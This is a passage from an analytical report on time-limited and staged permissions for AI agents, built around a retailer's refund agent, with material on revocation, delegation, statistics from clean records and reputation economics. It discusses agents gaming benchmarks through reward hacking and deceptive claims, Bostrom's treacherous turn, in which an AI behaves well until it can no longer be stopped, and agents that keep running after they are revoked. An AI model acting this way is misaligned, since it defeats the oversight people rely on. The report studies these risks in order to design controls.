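| 1 hour | Over 1 hour | $2,000 |
| 1 hour | 25 minutes | About $833 |
| 5 minutes | 25 minutes | About $167 |

Detection sometimes fails, so the retailer can't count on stopping the agent within 25 minutes. If it could, cutting the token's life from 24 hours to one would save nothing. If detection takes 25 minutes nine times out of ten and more than a day the tenth time, the average loss per fault is about $5,550 with the 24-hour token (0.9 × $833 + 0.1 × $48,000) and about $950 with the one-hour token. The saving comes from the rare slow case, which is also the case the retailer knows least about.

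The formula assumes a steady rate, but a thief with a stolen token can issue refunds faster than the agent does. At 40 refunds a minute, he could take $120,000 with a one-hour token. A cap that the payment system itself enforces is a better defence against this. The retailer's cap of $1,000 a day would limit the loss to $1,000, or $2,000 if a 24-hour token runs past midnight. The formula fits stolen data worst of all, because someone who can read customer records may copy all of them in the first few minutes, and withdrawing access after 25 minutes then saves very little.

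The breach at Salesloft Drift in 2025 involved both long-lived tokens and copied data. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies connect to their other systems, such as the customer database Salesforce. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, reports that attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' software. Many of the tokens still worked after months. When the attackers used them in August, the traffic looked like Drift's normal activity, and they reached the data of more than 700 organisations.

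Kolhe, who works for the identity company Okta, mainly blames the tokens' long life. This is partly right, because a token that expired in June would have been useless in August. But the attackers had been inside the systems that held the tokens. If those systems had automatically renewed short-lived tokens, the attackers could have kept taking new ones, and expiry would have helped only after Salesloft shut them out. The attackers also copied internal keys to other services, and cancelling the Drift tokens would not have cancelled those keys. Separately, each of the 700 organisations had to close its own access.

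Forgotten credentials appear to be common. According to figures Kolhe cites, credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are last needed, and 51 per cent of organisations have no formal process for withdrawing long-lived ones.

### When an agent passes work on

Agents can delegate to other agents. The refund agent might send a photographed receipt to a second agent that checks for forgery. The second agent needs some access of its own, but if the refund agent forwards its token, the second agent can also pay refunds, which its task doesn't require.

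Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should never pass on its full authority. It should issue a new permission that covers only what the sub-task requires. If the refund agent has permission P₁, the receipt checker P₂, and a translation agent that the checker calls on P₃, each must lie within the one before:

P₃ ⪯ P₂ ⪯ P₁

The receipt checker might get access to the photographs for one order for two minutes, with no power to pay. To enforce such limits, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens based on Macaroons, a design that lets each holder add restrictions but not remove any. Their example is a token that gives read-only access to one project folder on Google Drive. An agent that passes the token on could further restrict it to a single file and make it expire at 14:05.

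Tomašev and colleagues also propose limiting which permissions an agent may hand on, because an agent can be good at a job and still be a poor judge of whether another agent is good at it. An outside verifier would have to approve the transfer before such an agent delegates. They report no trial of these proposals.

Narrowing each permission does not limit the total. If an agent that may pay $1,000 a day lets five helpers pay $900 a day each, every helper has a lower limit than the agent, but together they can pay $4,500 a day. The payment system has to count all their payments against one limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions systems that track shared limits and withdrawn permissions for this kind of purpose.

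When the refund agent's permission ends, the authority it gave the receipt checker should end too. Expiry can ensure this in advance if no token outlasts the one it came from. Withdrawal is harder because it has to reach every token that agents have already handed out. Tomašev and colleagues want an automatic breaker that invalidates tokens along the whole chain when a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the failure this would prevent, in which an operator shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running unseen. It recommends passing the stop signal down to them and rechecking authority at every privileged action, especially after a delay or retry.

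But a helper may work for more than one agent. Suppose the receipt checker also serves the retailer's warranty desk, whose permission is still in force. Shutting down the checker would stop legitimate work. *VERA* (2026), a scheme for withdrawing single links in a chain, lets an agent keep working as long as another valid chain of permissions reaches it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, share that aim but point out a loophole: the checker could use its warranty permission to finish the refund agent's cancelled job. In their scheme, a pending job continues only if the system explicitly moves it to another permission that is sufficient on its own.

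Zhu and Wang mainly ask how an operator can tell that a withdrawal has worked. Suppose the refund agent puts a payment in the payment firm's queue at 14:00, and the retailer withdraws the permission at 14:01. The retailer sees that the agent has acknowledged the cancellation, that its token no longer works and that its process has stopped. The payment still goes out at 14:02, because the payment firm had already accepted it and does not check the token again.

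Their remedy is a fence, which checks each action at the point where it takes effect and refuses any that relies on the withdrawn permission. In their tests, an action that an agent had already scheduled went through in two runs where only the task was cancelled, and in one where the permission was ended at its source without a fence. The action was blocked in two runs with a fence, in a run after a restart, and in one with a leftover process. No outside provider took part, so the tests give little evidence of whether a payment firm would install such a fence or how well it would work there. If a provider offers no way to check, Zhu and Wang's protocol reports the result as indeterminate, however long the operator waits. In that case, the retailer would be wise to assume that the agent can still pay.

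### Expiry when conditions change

An expiry date is a crude test of whether a permission still makes sense. The retailer may have watched its agent through six quiet weeks before the January returns bring far more requests and more fraud. The agent has not changed and its 30 days have not run out, but the evidence for its permission comes from the quiet weeks.

Shajari builds this into the permission. A piece of evidence e, such as a test report, supports a permission at time t only if

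Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A report on a trading agent may be authentic and up to date, and therefore valid. If the tests assumed a calm market and prices are now swinging wildly, it no longer applies. The claims that rested on it lose their support, and the operator's policy can then reduce what the agent may do without anyone editing the policy.

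That leaves the actions the system has already approved. Shajari's answer is an authority epoch, a counter that goes up by one whenever the agent's authority changes. Every approval carries the number that was current at the time, and the system refuses an action q if

epoch of q ≠ current epoch

In his example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the counter moves to 42. The epoch check makes the system refuse the order, which then needs a fresh approval under the new limit. Without the check, a worker that treated everything in the queue as approved would send the order.

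The counter also changes when authority grows. If the retailer raised the refund limit from $50 to $100, the system would refuse a $12 refund that it had approved a minute earlier, although both limits allow it. Shajari mentions separate counters for separate kinds of action as a possible extension. He also warns that an attacker could raise false alarms to keep reducing the agent's authority, so that pending work is never carried out.

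He tested the design on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. When the market moved outside the conditions that the evidence covered, the agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent lost the right to trade live. It regained its authority under a new epoch when the market returned to normal. In a separate test, the system refused an order approved under epoch 1 after the counter had moved to 2, and the broker received nothing. Replacing the underlying model reduced the agent's authority, while changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly left the counter unchanged.

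These results show that the program follows Shajari's rules in scenarios he wrote himself, in one domain. He supplied the market change directly, so the tests do not measure how long a monitor would take to detect a real one. The old epoch stays in force during that delay. The stale order went straight to a local checkpoint in front of the broker, not through a queue as in the 41-to-42 example. A real broker that does not check epochs could still execute an order that passed the checkpoint just before the change.

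The method also does not determine how much authority to remove. In Shajari's tests, a cautious policy limited orders to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while a more tolerant policy given the same evidence allowed orders of $5,000 and continued live trading. The retailer would also have to make that choice, and it would need conditions it can measure. For example, it might suspend automatic refunds when the day's requests exceed twice the highest number in the agent's record.

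### Harm that expiry doesn't prevent

Under any permission, an agent can do some harm before the permission ends. Expiry does not recover the $833 that the agent pays out in 25 minutes, or information that it has already passed on. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that act inside a person's accounts, argues that withdrawal should cancel credentials, stop pending work and trigger any duty to delete data. Deletion, however, depends on the cooperation of whoever holds the copy.

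Tomašev and colleagues would let a failed task go automatically to another agent only if the task's effects are reversible. When a critical task with permanent effects fails, they want an immediate stop or a decision by a person. Sometimes an operator can also make an action reversible by delaying it. For example, the payment firm could hold every refund for an hour, a delay few customers would notice. If the retailer could cancel held payments, a fault it caught within 25 minutes would then cost nothing.

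Automatic renewal can cancel the benefit of expiry. A one-hour token that renews itself around the clock has the same exposure as a 24-hour token, $48,000 in the refund example. Kolhe recommends renewing access only while the context still justifies it, which makes the renewal check the important part. If the check only tests whether the agent is running, a faulty agent will pass. If it requires an employee to have completed the morning review, payments will stop whenever nobody does the review, even if the employee is only off sick. Some retailers will find these stoppages intolerable and remove the check.

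The 30-day permission has the same problem on a larger scale. A manager with a dozen to renew at the end of the month may approve them all without reading any, and the 97 per cent approval rate in Claude Code gives some reason to worry about this.

Expiry can also cause harm by interrupting work. If a token lapses after an agent has paid a refund but before it has marked the order as refunded, the next agent may think the refund is unpaid and pay it again. An agent that loses its authority after buying one half of a hedged position may leave its owner at greater risk than if it had finished. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents save partial work at checkpoints so that another agent can resume it, though they note that this won't suit every task. A checkpoint could prevent the duplicate refund only if the agent saved it after the payment and before the token lapsed.

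An operator can reduce this problem by ending an agent's right to start new work before its right to finish old work. The refund agent might stop taking new cases at 17:00 but keep a narrow permission until 17:05 to record or reverse what it has already done. Those five minutes add to the exposure, so the remaining permission is best kept as narrow as possible.

### Where the standards stand

The retailer can set these rules itself within its own company, but once a permission reaches another company's agent, the two companies have to agree on what a token means and how it ends. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the available standards in April 2026 and found that proving which software is running is the most mature part. SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work are ready for use, but they only establish identity. OAuth works for a permission that a user gives to one agent, but it cannot adequately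 track that permission through further agents.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has received several proposals. One, known as AIMS, combines existing standards into a scheme for agents' identities and life cycles. In April it was an individual submission, meaning its writers had put it forward themselves, and its security sections were unfinished. Shajari still called it a draft in November. He describes another proposal, for deciding whether an agent may take a particular action, as work in progress and not an IETF standard.

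NIST is at an earlier stage. Otsuka and colleagues point out that its concept paper on agent identity gives no guidance on implementation. NIST's cybersecurity centre is still inviting comments. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, began an initiative on standards for agents in February.

Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 per cent use shared keys for them. A company cannot withdraw a shared key from one agent without cutting off everything else that uses it. The retailer can fix that now by giving each agent its own identity and tokens that expire within minutes. But if its refund agent passes work to a courier's agent, which passes it to a third firm's agent, no finished standard yet ensures that the third firm's agent stops when the retailer withdraws the permission.

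## How much a clean record proves

A manager deciding whether to renew the refund agent's permission or move the agent up to stage 3 will want to see its record. Suppose the agent has paid 1,000 refunds and nobody has found a mistake in any of them. It may still make mistakes, but too rarely for one to have shown up in 1,000 cases. Simple arithmetic puts an upper limit on how often it makes them.

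### A record without failures

Let p be the probability that the agent gets a refund wrong. Assume that p is the same for every refund and that no outcome affects another. The agent then gets n refunds right in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 correct refunds in a row would happen about once in 23,000 attempts, so the manager can rule that rate out. At 0.1 per cent it would happen 37 per cent of the time, so she can't. By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5 per cent. The highest error rate still in play is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

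p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean refunds, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is 0.3 per cent, or three wrong refunds in every thousand.

| Clean refunds in a row | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

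AWS's score covers an agent's last 50 actions, but an agent that got all 50 right could still have an error rate of one in 17. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for accuracy above 99 per cent before the last promotion. An agent would need 299 cases without an error to demonstrate that, but the Alliance sets its requirement in weeks rather than cases. To show an error rate of one in 100,000, the refund agent would need about 300,000 refunds without an error, which would take just over two years at 400 a night.

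The same formula applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show a rate no higher than that with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years, because researchers would have to wait for about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure how safe they are. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test the injury rate.

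A retailer can tolerate an error rate in its refund agent that would be intolerable in cars on a road, but the assumption of independence is at least as doubtful for refunds. Suppose the 1,000 refunds concerned only 20 products, and the agent either understands the return rules for a product or gets all its refunds wrong. The record is then closer to 20 cases than 1,000, and the upper limit on the share of products it gets wrong is 14 per cent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a nuclear plant's protection system to show that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If its failures come in clusters, software with an unacceptable failure rate can be very likely to get through a long test without failing. Refunds paid by many copies of one agent raise a similar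 problem, and refunds paid by an earlier version may not count at all.

### Two mistakes in a hundred

The retailer's promotion rule allows up to 3 corrections in a window of 100 refunds, and its demotion rule applies above 5. An agent with 2 corrections is within both limits, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its underlying correction rate runs from 0.2 to 7.0 per cent. That rate could therefore be far below the promotion threshold or above the demotion threshold.

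An agent with a true error rate of 6 per cent on refunds would meet the 3 per cent test in about one window in seven. It would have a 79 per cent chance of meeting the test at least once in ten windows. A manager who waits for a good window before signing will therefore promote some bad agents. The demotion rule would catch such an agent in slightly more than half of later windows, if someone still checks the refunds.

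A stricter rule would use the upper limit instead of the observed rate. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of an imaginary law firm that wants an AI system to draft research memos. The firm decides beforehand to tolerate defects in up to 3 per cent of memos after a lawyer's review. With 1 defect in 200 memos, the 95 per cent upper limit is 2.35 per cent and the firm can go ahead. With 2 in 200 it is 3.11 per cent and the claim is "unresolved", meaning that the firm hasn't shown that the system is bad but needs more cases before it can call it good. By the same rule, the retailer's 2 in 100 has an upper limit of 6.2 per cent and is also unresolved. I think most records of this length should be called unresolved.

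### What the assessor knew beforehand

The 3/n rule uses only the record, but a retailer usually has other evidence, such as tests from before the launch. Bayesian inference combines the two. The assessor uses the other evidence to set a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate, and then updates it with the record. The result is also easier to interpret, because it is a 95 per cent probability that the error rate is below the limit. The classical figure means only that an agent with an error rate above the limit would produce such a clean record at most 5 per cent of the time.

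A record without failures contains little information, so the choice of prior can determine the conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that people tend to choose priors for mathematical convenience, which adds unjustified assumptions. They instead use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend. The method then reports the least favourable result across all the priors that fit those beliefs.

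For a record without failures she needs two numbers: an engineering goal ε, which is the error rate the designers aimed for, and her confidence θ that they achieved it. After n clean cases, she can be at least this confident that the error rate is no higher than some less ambitious limit p:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula is based on a pessimistic reading of the evidence. Under that reading, the designers either only just met their goal or missed it with a true rate just above p, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

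Suppose the retailer aimed for an error rate of 0.03 per cent and wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.3 per cent.

| Confidence beforehand that the agent meets the goal | Clean refunds needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 277 |
| 50% | 1,089 |
| 10% | 1,902 |
| No prior (the classical rule) | 998 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. If testers are already 90 per cent confident that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles without a death would be enough to show that it is at least as safe as one. If they are only 10 per cent confident, it would take 476 million miles, against RAND's 275 million. Strong prior evidence can replace a good deal of testing. But however long the clean record, the method never supports a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because the stated beliefs give no reason to expect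 anything better. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst-case prior for one question, such as whether the error rate is below a limit, may be too favourable for another, such as what the average error rate will be.

A single mistake greatly lengthens the record an agent needs. To account for one, the method needs a third number, the lowest error rate that is realistically possible. If the retailer sets it at one in 100,000, an agent with one mistake needs about 2,155 refunds to support the claim that 277 clean ones supported before. The classical calculation needs about 1,580. The Bayesian requirement grows so much because the pessimist can now suppose that a good agent would almost never make a mistake, which would make the mistake strong evidence that this agent isn't a good one.

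How much detail the record contains also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the assessor learns only that one failure happened, enough further clean operation restores her confidence. If she learns that it was a false alarm, and her other beliefs are the same, there may be no amount of clean operation that restores it, because those beliefs allow for a good monitor that never raises false alarms. She can avoid this by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of failure. Oddly, the vaguer record led to the more optimistic conclusion, even though the assessor used it as cautiously as she could. This is a reason for the retailer to log wrong payments and wrong refusals separately. The calculation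 also assumes that every label is correct, which is hard to ensure for refusals, since a customer the agent wrongly turned away may give up.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90 per cent confidence could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. The payment system's cap is a similar safeguard for the retailer, which can be very sure that no single refund exceeds $50. But the cap gives the retailer no reason to be confident that the agent recognises a forged receipt. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), which applied the same method to cars, said that nobody had yet solved the problem of justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability that people want. I expect this to be harder still for a language model that reads whatever a customer sends it.

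According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), only deployment at scale can settle how safe a self-driving car is, but the company wants to know that before it deploys. Deploying in stages can ease this problem. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues in which each period of safe operation supports a prediction about a limited period to come, so the early stages limit the risk while evidence builds up. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports their view that the practice is inevitable.

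A rough calculation shows why a clean record should justify only a limited number of further actions. With a prior that treats every error rate as equally likely, an agent that has handled n cases without error will get all of the next m right with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean refunds, that probability is 91 per cent for the next 100 but only 50 per cent for the next 1,000. The figures are only illustrative because the prior is not conservative, but they suggest that the number of actions a new permission covers should be proportional to the agent's record.

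### Mistakes that nobody caught

In practice, a clean refund is one in which nobody found a mistake, though this report has so far treated clean refunds as correct. When an employee approves a bad draft, it is recorded as a success and counts towards the agent's promotion.

Anthropic's experiment gives some idea of how often that could happen. Paid testers caught 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands, while the company's automated checker caught 89 per cent. The 1,053 testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

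The checker stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the checker let through. If human and machine errors were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the checker missed. So having a person review what the checker let through would have added very little, at least with people as inattentive as these.

Anthropic sells the product that contains the checker, so it benefits from a poor result for human reviewers. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and an employee who has to account for missing money may look more carefully. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a subtly wrong refund is probably easier to miss. The 13.6 per cent figure is reasonable for a stress test, but it is not a fixed rate for all human reviewers.

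Let d be the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. They then find a mistake in any one refund with probability d × p, and the limit from the record applies to that product. The limit on the true error rate is

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d ≈ 3/(n × d)

| Share of mistakes caught | Upper limit after 1,000 refunds with no mistake found |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 89% | 0.34% |
| 17% | 1.8% |
| 13.6% | 2.2% |
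| 5% | 6.0% |

If the retailer's reviewers catch errors at the same rate as the testers, its true error rate could be as high as about 2.2 per cent, or 22 wrong refunds in a thousand, despite its clean record. To bring that limit back down to 0.3 per cent, the retailer would need about 7,300 refunds with no errors found.

The rows for 17 and 5 per cent use the testers' catch rates early in a session and after 50 or more prompts. Most of a long record may therefore come from when reviewers were least alert. If an employee catches 17 per cent of mistakes in her first 50 refunds of a sitting and 5 per cent after that, 1,000 refunds in one sitting provide as much evidence as about 56 perfectly checked ones, and the upper limit is 5.3 per cent. If she checks the same refunds in 20 sittings of 50, they provide as much evidence as 170, and the limit falls to 1.8 per cent.

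The retailer can measure d by planting bad drafts in the queue, such as a refund for an item the customer never returned, and counting how many the reviewers stop. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks of this kind to see whether reviewers are still paying attention. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted drafts, the observed rate is 90 per cent, and the retailer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 80 per cent. The limit after 1,000 refunds is then about 0.37 per cent. Because either the record or the test could be unrepresentative, the retailer can have only 90 per cent confidence in that limit.

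The payment system has to block any planted case that a reviewer lets through. Planted cases also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because employees who catch every absurd amount may still miss a forged receipt. Planting can also change how reviewers behave. Reynolds cites research in which people's ability to detect errors depended on how common the errors were, as well as on workload and incentives. Reviewers who see a bad draft every day probably look harder than reviewers who haven't seen one for months. That makes planted cases useful in themselves, but the measured rate holds only while the retailer keeps planting them.

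Another option is to check fewer refunds, but more thoroughly. At a detection rate of 13.6 per cent, a cursory check of 1,000 refunds proves as much as a perfect check of 136. An employee who spent ten minutes on each of 136 randomly chosen refunds, using the order, the receipt and the warehouse record, would need about 23 hours. That seems reasonable for a decision about who may pay out $20,000 a day.

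### Successes that do not repeat

Like human reviewers, automatic tests record some successes that don't hold up. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) audited public results from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands to a computer and tests then grade the final state of the machine. Five agents had a total of 180 recorded passes on 66 tasks, and the researchers put each pass through four checks.

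| Check | What the researchers did | Passes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Ran the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output | 24 |
| Reward hacking | Traced the answer back, to see whether the agent had worked it out or had copied or invented it | 19 |
| Deception | Compared what the agent claimed at the end with the regraded result | 12 |
| Reliability | Compared five runs of the same task | 68 |

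Of the 180 passes, 76 (42 per cent) survived all four checks, and some of the others failed more than one. An AI model helped to label the evidence for some of the checks, but 90 of the 104 rejected passes failed regrading or repetition, and those results didn't depend on the model. On a second benchmark, a set of professional tasks called Agents' Last Exam, only 19 of 84 passes survived. The main problems there were results that the grader did not reproduce and answers with no traceable work behind them.

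A recorded pass can be real and still be a poor guide to the next attempt. An agent that completes a task on four runs out of five fails the reliability check, so it would be wrong to conclude that 58 per cent of the Terminal-Bench passes were false. On Agents' Last Exam, one model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. The reliability check is itself rather unreliable with five runs. That model's results varied on 25 per cent of 87 tasks in one round of tests, and on 46 per cent of 50 tasks drawn from the same set in another.

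The 3/n rule still holds when an agent's behavior varies randomly in this way. If the agent handles the same forged receipt correctly four times out of five, its one-in-five failures are part of p, and a long enough record of real requests will include some of them. The variation becomes a problem when an operator treats a single passed test as conclusive. A retailer that shows its agent one forged receipt before promotion, and sees it refuse, has learned much less than it may think. It would learn more by testing the same receipt twenty times.

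Sediqin and colleagues also found that when a recorded pass did vary, the repeat runs scored lower on average than the run on record, as one would expect when someone selects results because they are good. A manager who promotes an agent straight after its best window can expect a similar decline, and the correction rate may rise a little the following month.

The other checks apply fairly directly to refunds. An employee can recalculate the correct refund from the order and the policy. The log shows whether the agent looked up the order or guessed the amount, and the payment firm's ledger shows whether the refund the agent promised the customer was sent. But when the researchers planted the right answer in an agent's program so that the program merely printed it, the tracing caught only 2 cases in 45. A retailer's log could likewise show all the right steps even if the agent didn't use what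 it looked up.

### From small refunds to large ones

Stage 3 raises the agent's limit from $50 to $5,000. Even if the agent made mistakes as often as before, its record would justify the new limit much less well than the old one. At an error rate of 0.3 per cent, mistakes cost the retailer an average of 15 cents per refund for $50 refunds, but would cost $15 per refund for $5,000 refunds. To keep the average loss at 15 cents, the retailer would have to show an error rate a hundred times lower, which takes about 100,000 clean refunds instead of 1,000.

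There is also little reason to assume the error rate will stay the same. Someone who forges receipts has more to gain from a television than from a pair of socks. Large refunds also involve warranties, part payments and damaged goods, which rarely come up in refunds for socks. The promotion may even attract fraud once people discover that no employee checks expensive claims before the money goes out.

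To spot such gaps, Reynolds describes each body of evidence by the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. If the evidence and the intended use differ on any of these, someone has to justify the step from one to the other separately. In the refund example, the agent may be the same if nobody has changed it, and the morning review is the same. But calling both jobs "refunds" hides two differences. The population is different, because the new permission covers claims that the old one excluded. The outcome that matters is also different, because the record is a count of mistakes and the retailer now worries about money.

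A shared label can be misleading because tasks under it may have very different error rates. In Reynolds's example, which uses invented figures, a law firm tests the same system, with the same review procedure, on two kinds of question in employment law. Reviewers find a defect in 1 of 200 memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable, and in 18 of 200 on how much notice an employee should get. The general problem is real. Reynolds recalls that companies advertised legal research tools as free of made-up content because the tools searched a trusted database. When researchers tested two of them, more than 17 per cent of queries produced made-up content.

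Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much a car's clean record in one city proves about its safety in another, and the same calculation applies to a new version of the car. After 69 million miles without a death in the first city, an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous needs about 19 million more miles there. If she is only 80 per cent sure, she needs about 170 million.

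With the retailer's figures from before, an agent with 277 clean small refunds would need 80 clean large ones if the manager is 99 per cent sure that large refunds are no harder for it, and 729 if she is 80 per cent sure. The 729 is more than the 277 she would need if she had separate grounds for 90 per cent confidence in the agent's handling of large refunds, because the belief that large refunds are probably no harder is weaker than direct evidence that the agent handles them well. Beyond a certain point, a longer record of clean small refunds raises the number of large ones required, because it increasingly suggests that small refunds are exceptionally easy, while the doubt about the large ones remains.

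The more practical answer is to collect evidence on large refunds before the agent is allowed to pay them. The ladder already allows this, because at stage 2 the agent still drafts every refund above $50 for an employee to check. The retailer only has to keep a separate record of those drafts and plant some bad ones among them. If 8 of the 400 requests a night are for more than $50, it will have 240 drafts after 30 days. If the checking is perfect and finds no mistakes by the agent, the upper limit on the error rate is then 1.2 per cent. Collecting 1,000 drafts would take 125 nights. Relying on this record still means assuming that the agent will behave the same way once no employee checks its refunds before they are paid.

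At an error rate of 1.2 per cent, mistakes on $5,000 refunds could cost the retailer an average of $62 per refund. A limit of $500 would reduce that to about $6 and let the agent build up a record on mid-sized refunds first. The table goes straight from $50 to $5,000 to keep it to three rows, but the evidence supports adding limits in between.

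## Good behaviour that lasts only while the stakes are low

The 3/n rule assumes that the refund agent makes mistakes at the same rate whatever is at stake. That assumption fails for a party that wants authority for its own ends. Such a party pays every $50 refund correctly, because a mistake could prevent its promotion, so its record looks just like an honest party's until the limit is $5,000 and it takes the money.

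Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she is dealing with a party of this kind. If honest and dishonest parties both always pay small refunds correctly, a clean record leaves her estimate at 10 per cent, whether it covers 1,000 refunds or a million. The record lowers her estimate only if dishonest parties sometimes slip. If a dishonest party mishandles one small refund in 1,000 on average, and an honest one never does, 1,000 clean refunds bring the probability down to about 4 per cent.

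### Partners who wait

The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain. The partner can show reliability only through actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by doing useful work. A partner with bad motives therefore also has a reason to do useful work, until it would gain more by exploiting that reputation.

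Joel Watson studied how partners can address this by adjusting the stakes. In his models, neither partner knows the other's motives, they set the stakes together, and each can betray the other at any time. *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) examines an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither partner gains by changing alone) in which the partners begin with low stakes. It is the only equilibrium that passes a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate. *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) finds that in the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and good and bad partners separate quickly. Two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

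In a description of his research project, Watson says that low early stakes may induce a party that wouldn't benefit from long-term cooperation to cheat early, when cheating does little damage. He gives the example of arms treaties, which countries usually agree to in phases. This sounds encouraging for staged permissions.

A bad partner cheats early only if he wouldn't gain more by waiting. Suppose he can betray once, loses a fifth of what he could take in any period when he behaves well, and values a gain next period at 95 per cent of the same gain now (a discount factor of 0.95). If he could take 50 today, he waits only if he could take more than about 63 next period. He would therefore betray at the first step if the stakes rose by a quarter at each step, but would wait if they jumped from 50 to 5,000.

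If correct refunds cost the party nothing, it waits for anything above 52.6, and if it also doesn't mind delay, it waits for any increase. Starting small then still limits early losses, but it no longer separates good parties from bad ones.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the treacherous turn. An AI system has aims that conflict with those of its makers. It behaves well while it is weak, because they could still shut it down or change it, and turns against them once they no longer can. Bostrom's argument assumes more about the agent than the economic models do. The system must have lasting aims of its own, understand how people would react to misconduct, and plan far ahead. The economists also rely on punishment as a protection, but in Bostrom's case nobody can punish the system after the turn.

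### When betrayal pays

A simple condition covers the ordinary case, in which a party that betrays someone loses its reputation and can start again under a new name. Honesty pays if

V ≥ G + βR − K

where V is the value of continuing honestly, G is the gain from one betrayal, R is the value of starting again, K is the cost of a new identity and β is the discount factor. A party that earns 10 per period, with a discount factor of 0.95, has

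V = 10 + 10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.95² + … = 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200

Suppose starting again is worth 150. It begins one period later, so its present value is 0.95 × 150 = 142.5. Betrayal is therefore worthwhile once the gain from it exceeds 57.5 plus the cost of a new identity.

To apply this to refunds, suppose the retailer hires an outside firm to run the agent, and let each unit be $100 and each period a month. The firm earns $1,000 a month, and theft is profitable only if it brings in more than $5,750 plus the cost of a new identity. At stage 2 the firm could steal $1,000 before the morning review exposed it, so it stays honest. At stage 3 the daily limit is $20,000, so unless a new identity costs more than $14,250, the promotion makes theft profitable even though the firm's motives haven't changed.

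Any firm that cares only about money is trustworthy at stage 2 but not at stage 3, so spotting bad firms isn't enough to protect the retailer. The retailer could raise the fee to make honesty worthwhile, but it would have to reach about $3,480 a month if starting again remains worth three-quarters of continuing. The law also helps, because a firm with a known address can expect a lawsuit or a prosecution, which adds to what it would lose by betrayal in the same way as K.

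### A good reputation as a temptation

In that example, the retailer decides whether to promote the agent. In an open market, customers promote an agent by giving it more business as its reputation grows. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this case and applies the model mainly to markets on public blockchains, where an agent can build a public history under an identity that can't be traced to a known person or company.

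They distinguish the level of a reputation, F, from its maturity, M, which is how much evidence supports it. Both run from 0 to 1. A perfect rating from three customers has a high level and low maturity, and attracts less business than the same rating from 3,000. In their simulations the volume of business is

v = √(F × M)

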